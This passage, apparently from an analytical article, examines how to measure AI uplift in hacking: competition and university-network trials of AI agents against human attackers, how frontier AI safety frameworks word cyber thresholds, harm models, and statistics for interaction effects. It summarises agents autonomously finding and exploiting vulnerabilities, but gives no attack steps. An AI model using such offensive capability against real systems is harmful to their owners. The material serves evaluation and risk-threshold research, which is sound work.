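NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition with 36 challenges held in November 2025, provides the operator-only rate that the university study lacks. Hack The Box analysed 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted teams that attempted at least one challenge. People supervised the agents in the AI-assisted teams, so the competition provides data for the "operator only" and "both" conditions but not for "agent only".

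The human-only and AI-assisted rates in the table come from the company's report, and the effect measures follow from them.

| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least one challenge | 46.0% | 72.5% | +26.5 points | 1.6 | 3.1 | 0.51 |
| Solve rate, "Very Easy" challenges | 19.1% | 42.6% | +23.5 points | 2.2 | 3.1 | 0.71 |
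| Solve rate, "Easy" challenges | 5.9% | 20.1% | +14.2 points | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.85 |

(The report prints 73.3% for the AI-assisted teams in the first row, but its own count of 87 teams out of 120 is 72.5%.)

In the last two rows, whether AI helps more on easier or harder challenges depends on the measure. From Very Easy to Easy challenges, the advantage of AI-assisted teams shrinks by 9 percentage points and they avoid a smaller share of failures, but the risk ratio and the odds ratio both rise.

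Hack The Box uses risk ratios and concludes that the advantage of AI peaks on Medium challenges, at 3.89 times the human-only solve rate, and falls to 2.97 times on Hard ones. It advises employers to give AI tools first to mid-career staff, who work on tasks of medium difficulty. Measured as a difference in solve rates, the advantage is probably larger on Very Easy challenges, at 23.5 percentage points, than on Medium ones. If human-only teams solved Medium challenges no more often than Easy ones (5.9%), the advantage on Medium challenges was at most about (3.89 − 1) × 5.9 = 17 points. An employer who wanted the most extra solutions would then start with the easiest tasks, unless solving a harder one was worth more.

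These ratios also depend on how the company averages them. It calculates a ratio for each challenge and then takes the mean. A challenge that 1% of human-only teams and 6% of AI-assisted teams solved therefore contributes a ratio of 6, although the difference is only 5 percentage points. For Very Easy challenges, this method gives 2.40, compared with 2.23 from dividing the two average solve rates.

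The same issue affects the report's two main figures. The solve rate was 3.2 times as high among all active teams and 70% higher (27% against 16%) among teams that solved at least one challenge. If the 27% and 16% are simple averages, including the teams that solved nothing, whose solve rate is zero, lowers them to about 19.6% and 7.4%, a ratio of 2.7. The remaining difference between 2.7 and 3.2 probably comes from averaging the ratios.

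For teams of different rank, the report gives only ratios. The AI-assisted solve rate was 3.2 times the human-only rate across all teams, 2.84 times in the top 25% of each group, 2.3 times in the top 10% and 1.69 times in the top 5%. The gap in percentage points probably widens towards the top, although the company describes the falling ratios as convergence. Strong teams solve more challenges, so a smaller ratio can go with a larger difference. The average human-only solve rate was 7.4%, which puts the overall gap at about 16 percentage points. The gap in the top 5% is larger than that if the human-only teams there solved more than about 24% of the challenges, or roughly 9 of the 36. They very likely did, since the best human-only team solved all 36.

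The best AI-assisted team solved 32 challenges, which the company treats as evidence that people still lead on the hardest work. However, there were 958 human-only teams and only 120 AI-assisted ones, so the best human-only team would tend to beat the best AI-assisted team even if the two groups were equally good.

None of these figures isolates the effect of AI, because teams chose whether to use it, and strong teams may adopt new tools sooner. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 54 teams registered agents for a later competition, the company's 2026 event, and that agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100. About 61% of the teams with agents therefore finished in the top 100. The company did not claim that the agents put them there. If strong teams were quicker to adopt AI at NeuroGrid, all four measures overstate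 its effect.

Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the findings, because it sells cybersecurity training and its report recommends that employers train staff both in security and in directing AI agents. The report calls NeuroGrid the largest controlled comparison of its kind, but the control was that both groups received the same challenges at the same time. The speed comparison also depends on how the times are summarized. Using medians, the report finds AI-assisted teams 1.4 times as fast across all teams that solved a challenge, whereas Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average.

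### Professionals against agents

Lin and colleagues compared people with agents but did not test them working together. Ten cybersecurity professionals, six existing AI agents and a new agent called ARTEMIS looked for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals agreed to work for at least 10 hours, and the researchers scored the first 10 hours of ARTEMIS's work. A researcher watched the agents and could stop them, but did not help them attack. The study therefore provides data for the operator-only and agent-only conditions.

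The better of two versions of ARTEMIS came second overall, scoring 95.2. The best professional scored 111.4, and the ten professionals averaged 61.2. Nine of the 11 weaknesses the agent reported were valid. The score combines technical complexity with severity, and the ranking depends on their weights. The agent ranked second on severity alone and third on complexity alone.

All ten professionals found at least one critical weakness that gave them control of a system, so the operator's success rate is 100% on a yes-or-no outcome that treats the whole network as one target. ARTEMIS must also have found critical weaknesses, because its nine valid findings earned 54 points for severity, and nine findings below the critical level could have earned at most 45. A team condition scored on the same yes-or-no outcome could not have shown that working together helped.

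The success rate is much lower if each weakness counts as a separate target. The professionals found 49 different weaknesses between them, most of which only one or two people discovered. The average professional found about 7, a success rate of 14%. The true rate is lower still, because the 49 include only weaknesses that at least one of them found. This definition leaves plenty of room for a team to do better, and the small overlap in findings suggests that different attackers often notice different things. The same ten people have a success rate of 100% or 14%, depending on what counts as a target, but the remaining conditions must be known before we can say whether the scales are much more likely to disagree about one of these rates than the other.

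How a study defines success can matter as much as how it defines a target. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) compares AI agents that attack with AI agents that defend, and reports both differences in success rates and odds ratios. When a patch counted whether or not the service stayed available, the odds of breaking in were about a third of the odds of patching a weakness. When the service also had to stay available, the difference between attack and defence was no longer statistically significant.

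## Which scale answers a question about risk thresholds

Developers and regulators test hacking ability partly to decide when an AI system needs stronger safeguards. To make that decision, they set a risk threshold, which is a level of capability or expected harm that requires action. The threshold can be an absolute success level, a multiple of what attackers can already do, or an increase in expected harm, and each kind needs a different measure.

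| Kind of threshold | Measure | Value in the main example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute success level | The success rate itself | 75% for the team, 40% for the agent alone |
| Multiple of existing capability | Risk ratio | The agent makes the operator 2.5 times as successful |
| Increase in expected harm | Risk difference × attempts × harm per success | 45 points × attempts × harm per success |

Checking an absolute threshold requires only the team's success rate. If the threshold for a person working with an agent is 70%, the example's team crosses it at 75%, whatever the operator or the scanner achieves alone. Interaction and the choice of scale matter only if the laboratory hasn't tested the team and has to predict its rate from the other three success rates. Adding the separate effects predicts 65%, which is below the threshold, and multiplying the odds ratios predicts 84%, which is above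 it.

Whether an agent crosses a threshold stated as a multiple depends heavily on the starting success rate. If the threshold is a tripling of success, the example's agent crosses it when helping the scanner, whose success rate it multiplies by 8, but not when helping the operator, whose rate it multiplies by 2.5. Even a perfect agent could not reach a fivefold threshold with that operator, who already succeeds 30% of the time. An attacker who goes from 1 success in 100,000 attempts to 10 would cross the fivefold threshold while still failing almost every time.

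Expected harm depends on the number of extra intrusions, so estimating it requires the risk difference. Epidemiologists make the same argument about preventing cases of disease. The risk difference must still be multiplied by the number of attempts and the average harm of a successful intrusion, which a trial doesn't measure.

Some thresholds can be applied without choosing a scale because they depend only on which of two success rates is higher. A regulator might require action once novices with AI succeed as often as professionals without it. If the novices reach 28% and the professionals 40%, the novices fall short whether one subtracts the rates, divides them or compares their odds.

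### When odds would be the right measure

None of the three kinds of threshold requires an odds ratio. Odds compare successes with failures, and a failed attack usually adds little to the harm. The agent multiplies the operator's odds of success by 7, which raises the success rate from 30% to 75%. The same odds ratio would raise a 1% success rate to 6.6%, which would add far fewer intrusions.

Odds do have a direct meaning for an attacker who has to stop at the first failure, for example because it leads to arrest. If each attempt succeeds independently with chance p, the average number of targets compromised before the first failure is

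p / (1 − p)

which is the odds of success. The example's operator would compromise 0.43 targets on average before failing, and the team 3. The agent multiplies the total by 7, which is the odds ratio. A threshold on that multiple would therefore be an odds-ratio threshold, although the added harm would still depend on the difference, about 2.6 targets. Many attackers can fail repeatedly at little cost, so this is probably a special case.

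### How current frameworks word their thresholds

AI developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves legal purposes, has three cyber tiers and covers California's AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one cyber level. The EU code describes the risk of cyber offence in general terms. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reproduces that description in its template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025).

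| Threshold | Wording in brief | Kind | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Mainly absolute | How often the attacks must succeed |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks given only a broad goal | Absolute | How often it must succeed, and how many systems count as "many" |
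| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Gives small organisations "substantial capability uplift" by removing the same bottlenecks | Increase in capability | Whether to measure uplift as a difference or a ratio, and how much is substantial |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Gives enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Expected harm | How much harm is severe, and how to calculate it |
| EU code, cyber offence | Significantly lowers barriers to entry, or significantly increases potential impact | Increase in capability or harm | The scale and size of "significantly" |
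| METR's example tier | Solves, with 50% reliability, challenges that take a median expert eight hours | Absolute | Which challenges to use |

OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns an agent working without human help, so an interaction with an operator doesn't affect whether a model meets it. In August 2026, while GPT-6 Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By September it had concluded that the model met the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it also built a test from 20 more recent ones. In separate tests led by experts, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a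 hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

All of this evidence comes from the agent-only condition. OpenAI compared the model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol but reported no success rate for people working without AI and no uplift ratio, neither of which the threshold requires. A successful demonstration shows that a model can do something, though not how often. This may be enough when attackers can reuse one newly discovered flaw against many victims.

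Wording a threshold as "cannot rule out" also affects when a system crosses it. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate and an agent compromises 8 of 20 targets. Its measured rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 64%, so an evaluator could not rule out that the agent had reached the threshold. The same approach works with ratios and differences, as long as the interval is for the measure the threshold uses.

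The wording of Tier 2 does not specify a scale. If AI raised a small organisation's success rate from 1% to 4%, the fourfold increase would sound substantial, but the difference of 3 percentage points might not. OpenAI describes its tiers as measurable thresholds, but the published descriptions of the cyber tiers contain no numbers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to look for bottlenecks in attacks where AI could give "meaningful uplift", which could be measured on either scale.

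Google's wording is closer to a difference, because "additional" harm is harm with AI minus harm without it. Google specifies a world without generative AI as the baseline, but when it decides whether to release a model that has reached the threshold, it also considers what other public models can do. These two baselines can give very different results. If a public agent already raised the example's operator from 30% to 60%, a new agent that achieved 75% would add 45 percentage points to the operator's unaided rate but only 15 to the rate with the public agent. The risk ratio would be 2.5 relative to the unaided rate and 1.25 relative to the rate with the public agent.

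The EU wording covers more than success rates. Lower barriers to entry could mean more attackers as well as more success for novices, and greater impact could mean more harm from each success. The code does not prescribe tier definitions, according to METR, but developers should include at least one tier beyond their models' current capabilities. Once an agent compromises every target, as GPT-6 Astra did in its completed runs on Zero Energy, such a tier would need harder targets or a different measure.

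METR's example threshold specifies both the success rate and the difficulty of the tasks, and it applies to the AI system alone. If the main example's targets were eight-hour challenges, the agent's 40% success rate would fall short of that threshold, even though an operator using the agent would succeed 75% of the time. METR suggests that developers could add tiers for uplift.

### Where developers do use multiples

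The threshold table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no row for cyberattacks. Anthropic covers cyber offence in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's law. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests it presented. Comparing models shows progress without measuring how much either one adds to what a person can do.

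The scaling policy does use multiples for AI research. One condition is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of 5). The other is that AI progress becomes twice as fast, probably because of automation. The only multiple in OpenAI's table of thresholds also concerns AI research. One sign that a model has reached the Critical level for self-improvement is that developing a new generation of models takes one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024.

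Anthropic defines doubled AI progress as two normal years of progress in one. If developers normally achieve a ninefold improvement in a year, from three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, doubled progress would be an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one. This definition doubles the logarithm of the improvement. A multiple for hacking uplift would need a similar explanation, because "twice as capable" could refer to the success rate, the odds, the speed or the difficulty of the targets.

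### From success rates to expected harm

Google's threshold requires an estimate of harm, and the organisation SaferAI has built models to produce one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from December 2025, describes nine of them, each for a different kind of attack. Every model combines four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

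The researchers first estimated each factor with little or no use of AI, using threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. They repeatedly drew random values for all the factors and recalculated the damage, so that the total reflected the uncertainty in these estimates.

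A trial's success rates belong in the model's third factor. For attacks led by people, the operator's rate is the value without AI and the team's rate is the value with it. For unattended attacks, the scanner's rate is the value without AI and the agent's rate is the value with it. Using the rates this way makes sense only if the trial's attackers and targets resemble those in the model.

Because the four factors multiply, ratios are convenient for describing how AI changes the total. Suppose the example's operators make 1,000 attempts a year without AI and succeed in 300. With agents, they make 5,000 attempts and succeed in 75% of them, or 3,750. The success rate is 2.5 times as high and there are 5 times as many attempts, so there are 12.5 times as many intrusions.

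| Change | Added intrusions |
|---|---|
| Higher success rate only | 450 |
| More attempts only | 1,200 |
| Both | 3,450 |

The two separate gains add up to 1,650, so another 1,800 intrusions occur only because both changes happen together. This interaction accounts for more than half of the increase on the difference scale, although there is no interaction on the ratio scale. An evaluator who added up separate estimates of the effects of better attacks and more attacks would miss much of the harm.

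In seven of the nine scenarios, the SaferAI models give a higher total risk with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. No single factor accounts for most of the increase across the scenarios. SaferAI calls a greater number of attacks "volume uplift" and the ability to attack larger, more valuable or better-defended victims "target uplift". A trial with fixed targets and a fixed number of attempts measures neither kind of uplift.

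The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions because the estimates are so uncertain. Nine human experts provided estimates for only one scenario. Language models playing the role of experts provided estimates on a larger scale, and they estimated a lower total risk than the human experts did. The human experts disagreed much more about how AI affects the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about how it affects probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. A more precise success rate from a trial would therefore remove only part of the uncertainty about harm.

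Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that capability tests need to be combined with evidence about how often attackers use AI and what damage results. Swanda also worked on the SaferAI models. They give the example of phishing, where studies had shown that language models could write effective emails, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Another group's count fell sharply in 2023 after a provider of free web domains shut down. The difficulty of writing emails may not have limited the number of attacks, although slow adoption of AI could also explain the figures.

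### Where the added intrusions occur

The main example shows how the number of attempts can outweigh the interaction. Suppose attackers make 20,000 unattended attempts and 1,000 operator-led attempts every year, and agents do not change these numbers. The unattended attempts use the scanner now and would use the agent in future.

| | Unattended attacks | Operator-led attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without the agent | 5% | 30% |
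| Success rate with the agent | 40% | 75% |
| Risk difference | +35 points | +45 points |
| Risk ratio | 8 | 2.5 |
| Odds ratio | 12.7 | 7.0 |
| Attempts per year | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Added intrusions per year | 7,000 | 450 |

The agent adds more intrusions per attempt when an operator directs it, but it adds over 15 times as many in total through unattended attacks. Both ratios are also higher for unattended attacks, but that doesn't make them a better guide to the total. If there were 500 unattended attempts instead of 20,000, the ratios would be the same, but the agent would add only 175 intrusions through unattended attacks, fewer than the 450 it adds through operator-led ones.

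The interaction contrast of 10 points corresponds to 100 of the 450 operator-led intrusions. An evaluator who assumed that the agent adds 35 points for everybody would miss these 100, which are just over 1% of the 7,450 added intrusions. The sign of the interaction hardly affects the total in this case, though it would matter more if most attacks had an operator.

Accounting for damage per intrusion can reverse the order again. If an unattended intrusion costs its victim $10,000 on average and an operator-led one costs $500,000, the agent adds $70 million of damage through unattended attacks and $225 million through operator-led ones. The agent adds more damage through operator-led attacks whenever an operator-led intrusion costs more than about 15.6 times as much as an unattended one.

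Many thresholds concern catastrophes rather than total damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company's governance framework includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Thousands of small intrusions that together cost $1 billion would not meet that threshold unless they were part of the same incident.

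For such thresholds, success against the most important targets matters more than the average success rate. Suppose attackers make 10 independent attempts a year on systems whose compromise would cost at least $1 billion, and AI raises the chance of success from 1% to 5% per attempt. The chance of at least one such incident a year rises from about 10% to about 40%. The expected number of incidents rises from 0.1 to 0.5, which adds at least $400 million to expected annual damage, more than all the ordinary intrusions in the example. An evaluator who averaged all targets together could easily overlook this effect, because the difference per attempt is only 4 points, compared with 35 and 45 points on ordinary targets.

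### From test targets to real ones

The calculation so far assumes that success rates in a trial match those in the real world, which they probably don't. Real organisations may have security staff who respond to an attack, and attackers may choose easier targets than those a laboratory builds. Someone who favours ratios could reply that the agent's ratio may carry over even if the success rates do not, since ratios vary less across medical trials than differences do.

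The choice of scale for this step can greatly change the forecast. Suppose operators without AI succeed on 2% of real targets, compared with 30% in the trial. The next table shows the result of applying the agent's effect on the operator to that lower rate.

| Scale | Agent's effect in the trial | Predicted rate with the agent | Added intrusions per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 2.5 | 5% | 30 |
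| Odds ratio | 7.0 | 12.5% | 105 |
| Difference | +45 points | 47% | 450 |
| Failure ratio | 0.36 | 65% | 630 |

The highest forecast is 21 times the lowest. If the real targets are much harder than those in the trial, adding 45 percentage points to a rate of 2% seems implausible, which is a strong reason not to simply transfer the difference. But the risk ratio could also be wrong, because the agent might help much more on hard targets, where operators have more room to improve, or fail completely against defences that the trial left out. Only results from targets of different difficulty could show which effect stays roughly constant.

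The odds ratio may therefore help predict success rates even though no threshold requires one. An evaluator could use it to estimate the success rate on real targets, then subtract the starting rate to find the added intrusions, which are the measure of harm.

Estimating harm from a risk ratio requires a realistic starting rate, even if the ratio was chosen because test rates are unrealistic. A risk ratio of 2.5 adds 30 intrusions per 1,000 attempts if the operators' starting rate is 2%, but only 0.3 if it is 0.02%.

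The starting rate is hard to find because failed attacks often go unnoticed or unreported. This makes the risk ratio more practical than the difference, since an evaluator can apply it to a count of successful attacks without knowing the number of attempts. If incident records show 300 operator-led intrusions a year, a ratio of 2.5 implies 750 with the agent, or 450 more. To get the same answer from the difference, the evaluator would also have to know that the 300 intrusions came from 1,000 attempts. Using the ratio this way works only if the records are reasonably complete, the attackers were not already using AI, and the agent does not change the number of attempts.

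## Estimating and reporting interaction on both scales

A trial measures each success rate on a limited number of targets, so chance affects the rates and any interaction calculated from them. Estimating an interaction starts with counting the successes and failures in each condition. The main example has 100 targets per condition, each attacked once.

| Condition | Compromised | Not compromised |
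|---|---|---|
| Neither (scanner) | 5 | 95 |
| Operator only | 30 | 70 |
| Agent only | 40 | 60 |
| Both (the team) | 75 | 25 |

### Intervals from eight counts

The interaction contrast is 75 − 30 − 40 + 5 = 10 points. Its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, comes from the four rates and the number of attempts n in each condition:

standard error = √[p00(1 − p00)/n00 + p10(1 − p10)/n10 + p01(1 − p01)/n01 + p11(1 − p11)/n11]

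The four terms are added even though the contrast subtracts two of the rates, because an error in any rate makes the result less certain. Here the standard error is √[(0.0475 + 0.21 + 0.24 + 0.1875)/100], or 8.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −6 to +26 points.

For the ratio of odds ratios, the calculation uses natural logarithms, because the chance errors of a ratio are more symmetrical on that scale. The standard error of the logarithm is the square root of the summed reciprocals of all eight counts:

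√(1/5 + 1/95 + 1/30 + 1/70 + 1/40 + 1/60 + 1/75 + 1/25) = 0.59

The logarithm of 0.55 is −0.59. Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.59 and exponentiating the results gives an interval from 0.17 to 1.77. *Interaction between two exposures* (Huang, Kockum and Stridh, 2020) gives the matching formula for a single odds ratio, which uses only the four counts from the two conditions being compared.

Cortina-Borja, Smith and colleagues (2009), in *The synergy factor*, apply this method to two gene variants and Alzheimer's disease. The odds ratios were 0.74 for one variant alone, 2.41 for the other alone and 4.93 for both. The product of the first two is 1.79, so the ratio of odds ratios is 2.76, with an interval from 1.25 to 6.09. They warn against treating a large joint odds ratio as synergy, since separate odds ratios of 3 and 5 give a joint odds ratio of 15 without any synergy. They noticed at least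 20 published claims of interaction in Alzheimer's genetics that this calculation refutes.

The formula changes slightly for risk ratios and failure ratios. For the ratio of risk ratios, the squared standard error of the logarithm is the sum of (1/successes − 1/attempts) over the four conditions. The ratio of failure ratios uses failures in place of successes. The next table gives all four intervals for this trial and for one with the same rates but 400 targets per condition.

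| Measure of interaction | Estimate | 95% interval, 100 per condition | 95% interval, 400 per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction contrast | +10 points | −6 to +26 | +2 to +18 |
| Ratio of odds ratios | 0.55 | 0.17 to 1.77 | 0.31 to 0.99 |
| Ratio of risk ratios | 0.31 | 0.12 to 0.80 | 0.19 to 0.50 |
| Failure measure | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.84 | 0.46 to 0.69 |

With 100 targets per condition, neither the contrast nor the ratio of odds ratios shows a significant interaction. With 400, the contrast is significantly positive and the ratio of odds ratios is significantly below 1. These results are compatible because a positive contrast means that the team's rate is above 65%, and a ratio below 1 means that it is below 84%. The other two measures give significant interactions in opposite directions even with 100 targets. More data can therefore make a disagreement between scales clearer but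 can't remove it.

### How many targets a trial needs

Interactions are harder to estimate than average effects. In the example, the agent's average effect is 40 points (the mean of 35 without an operator and 45 with one), with a standard error of 4.1 points. The interaction contrast's standard error is exactly twice as large. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) derives the same doubling for trials in general. A trial therefore needs four times as many targets to estimate the interaction as precisely as the average effect. If the interaction is half the size of the average effect, the trial needs 16 times as many targets for the same precision relative to size. In the example, the interaction is a quarter of the size, so the factor is 64.

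If the example's rates are the true ones, a trial with 400 targets per condition would have about a two-in-three chance of finding a significant contrast and about a one-in-two chance of finding a significant ratio of odds ratios. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 540 targets per condition for the contrast and about 790 for the ratio of odds ratios.

Running the scanner on more targets is an easy way to make the ratio of odds ratios more precise. The variance of the log ratio is the sum of the reciprocals of the eight counts, and the scanner's five successes contribute 0.2 of the 0.353 total, more than the other seven counts combined. If the laboratory ran the scanner on 1,000 targets and kept 100 in each of the other conditions, the interval for the ratio would shrink from 0.17–1.77 to 0.25–1.22. The interval for the additive contrast would hardly change, because the scanner contributes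 only 7% of that contrast's variance.

### What each regression model tests

Researchers usually estimate interactions with a regression model, which can also adjust for other variables, such as the difficulty of each target. Let O be 1 if an operator takes part and 0 otherwise, and define A in the same way for the agent. The model contains a term for O, a term for A and a term for their product, O × A, which is nonzero only when both take part. The meaning of the product term depends on which quantity the model expresses as the sum of these terms.

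| Model | Equation with the example's rates | What the product term measures |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Success rate = 0.05 + 0.25 O + 0.35 A + 0.10 OA | Interaction contrast, 0.10 |
| Log | ln(success rate) = −3.00 + 1.79 O + 2.08 A − 1.16 OA | Logarithm of the ratio of risk ratios, ln 0.31 |
| Logistic | ln(odds) = −2.94 + 2.10 O + 2.54 A − 0.59 OA | Logarithm of the ratio of odds ratios, ln 0.55 |

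Testing whether the product term is zero therefore tests a different hypothesis in each model. In Thompson and Zhao's asbestos data, for example, the test detected an interaction in the linear model but not in the log or logistic models.

Model fit cannot show which of the three models is right, because each has four coefficients and the trial has four rates, so all three reproduce the rates exactly. Whitcomb and Naimi make the general point that data and model fit cannot determine the appropriate scale. Dropping the product term because it is not significant would impose one scale's benchmark on the results, and the three models would then predict different rates for the team.

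### Differences from a logistic model

Many researchers use logistic regression because its predicted rates always stay between 0 and 100%, but its product term measures interaction only on the odds scale. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, showed that the interaction in probabilities can have the opposite sign to the product term, and that standard software did not calculate that interaction's significance. The signs differ in the main example, where the product term is −0.59 and the contrast in rates is +10 percentage points.

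The mistake was widespread. *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models* (Norton, Wang and Ai) reports that 72 articles in 13 economics journals between 1980 and 2000 used product terms in nonlinear models, and none interpreted the coefficient correctly. *Interactions in Logit Regressions* (Simonsohn, 2017) ranked the 2003 paper as the tenth most cited economics article of the century so far. The problem is also common in medicine. *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes* reviewed 52 randomised trials in prominent journals and found that many misread product terms or reported only relative measures, although about two-thirds of the trials had a statistician as a co-author.

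The remedy is to turn the model's predictions back into success rates:

1. Fit a logistic model with terms for the operator, the agent, their product and the difficulty of the target.
2. Use the model to predict every target's chance of compromise in all four conditions, including those in which nobody attacked it.
3. Average the predictions for each condition over all the targets, which gives four success rates.
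4. Calculate the contrast from those rates.

The evaluator can estimate the interval with the bootstrap, which repeats the whole procedure on many random resamples of the data. Norton and colleagues instead use the delta method, which approximates the standard error from the uncertainty in the model's coefficients.

In the earlier equal mix of hard and easy targets, the product term is zero for both kinds, but averaging the predictions gives a contrast of +15.6 points. Averaging also corrects for an uneven allocation of targets. If the team happened to get 60% easy targets and each other condition about 47%, the raw rates would give a contrast of 22 points. The averaged predictions would still give 15.6, provided the model was right.

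The contrast can also vary in ways that a single number does not show. Here it is 31 points on hard targets and zero on easy ones. Greene (2010), in *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models*, replied to Ai and Norton that tests of such effects are not necessarily informative, and suggested ways of examining them without a test. Plotting the contrast against target difficulty would be one way to do this. The product term correctly tests for interaction on the odds scale, but it is an error to read its sign or significance as a statement about differences.

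### Relative excess risk due to interaction

Many epidemiological papers report additive interaction as the relative excess risk due to interaction, or RERI. The formula uses risk ratios, each counted from the reference condition:

RERI = team's risk ratio − operator's risk ratio − agent's risk ratio + 1

In the example, RERI is 15 − 6 − 8 + 1 = 2. Dividing the contrast by the scanner's rate gives the same number, 10/5 = 2, so RERI always has the same sign as the contrast. RERI was useful because some studies can estimate ratios but not rates. A case-control study, for instance, recruits people who have a disease and compares them with people without it, so it cannot measure how common the disease is.

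The size of RERI is hard to interpret because it depends on the reference rate. VanderWeele and Knol give an example in which two factors have a contrast of 2 points among both men and women. RERI is 1 for men and 2 for women only because the women's risk with neither factor is half the men's. Similarly, a better scanner could halve a laboratory's RERI by doubling the reference rate, without changing the contrast.

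A more useful summary is the share of the team's advantage that comes from the interaction. In the example, the team beats the scanner by 70 points. The operator's separate effect accounts for 25 of these (36%), the agent's for 35 (50%) and the interaction for 10 (14%). The shares are harder to interpret when the interaction is negative, because the separate effects then add up to more than 100%.

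Case-control studies often use odds ratios in place of risk ratios in the RERI formula. This works for rare diseases, where the two ratios are nearly equal, but it gives badly wrong estimates when intrusion success is common.

| Scanner, operator, agent, team | Interaction contrast | Correct RERI | RERI from odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 30%, 40%, 75% | +10 points | 2 | 37 |
| 30%, 60%, 60%, 90% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
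| 40%, 70%, 70%, 95% | −5 points | −0.125 | +22.5 |

The middle row matches a case from *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios*, in which Kalilani and Atashili (2006) simulated 100,000 sets of rates where each factor alone doubled the risk. They warned that the odds version can show an interaction where none exists, but reported that it never reversed the direction of one. The last row is a counterexample, and their own result implies others. Since the odds version is 15 when the contrast is zero, a slightly lower team success rate would make the contrast negative and leave the odds version well above zero. With a team rate of 88% in the middle row, for example, the contrast is −2 points and the odds version is +11.

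An evaluator with four success rates can report the contrast directly and doesn't need RERI. If a paper must report RERI for comparison with other work, it should use risk ratios. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* recommends estimating them with a log model or a robust Poisson regression when the outcome is common. Poisson regression was designed for counts, and the robust version corrects its standard errors for yes-or-no outcomes.

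### When a condition has no successes or no failures

If any of the eight counts is zero, the ratio of odds ratios is zero or undefined and its standard error is infinite. Cortina-Borja and colleagues use the usual correction of adding 0.5 to every count, but the size of the correction can determine the result even when the zero arose by chance.

Suppose the scanner and the operator perform as before, the agent compromises 90 of 100 targets, and the team compromises all 100. Adding 0.5 to every count gives a ratio of odds ratios of 3.1, with an interval from 0.15 to 63. Adding 1 instead gives 1.7, and adding 0.1 gives 14. The trial therefore provides almost no information about interaction on the odds scale.

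Penalised regression is a more systematic form of the same correction. It lowers a model's score when coefficients are extreme, which keeps the estimates finite. Firth's penalty, a common version, gives the same result as adding 0.5 to every count when the model includes only the four conditions. The advantage of penalised regression is that it also works when the model includes other variables.

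A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a statement of how plausible different success rates were before the trial, and updates it with the results. *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* covers RERI and related measures. In a hacking trial, the evaluator can draw many sets of four rates from the updated distribution and calculate the contrast and the ratio of odds ratios for each set, which gives intervals on both scales. The prior matters most where the data are weakest, so an evaluator with a zero count should try more than one prior.

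The contrast is much less sensitive to zeros. In this example it is −15 points, with an interval from −27 to −3, and a Bayesian analysis with uniform priors on the success rates gives nearly the same interval. The simple formula assigns no uncertainty to the team's 100% success rate, because p(1 − p) is zero when p = 1. This matters little with 100 targets but would be a serious flaw with 10.

### Repeated use of operators and targets

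The formulas assume that attempts are independent. A laboratory can rarely recruit 400 operators, so each one usually attacks several targets, and a skilled operator's results will tend to be better on all of them. Statisticians call such related results clustered. If each operator makes m attempts and the correlation between two attempts by the same operator is r, the variance of the success rate is larger by a factor of

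1 + (m − 1) × r

Suppose 20 operators work alone on 20 targets each, and 20 others do the same with the agent. A correlation of 0.1 between outcomes from the same operator multiplies the variance by 2.9 in both conditions. The interval for the contrast widens from between +2 and +18 points to between −2 and +22, so the interaction is no longer significant.

Using the same operators in both conditions would cancel out much of the difference in skill, because the contrast subtracts the operators' results without the agent from their results with it. Each operator would need different targets in the two conditions, because people remember how a machine works. The order of the conditions would also need to be random, because people improve with practice.

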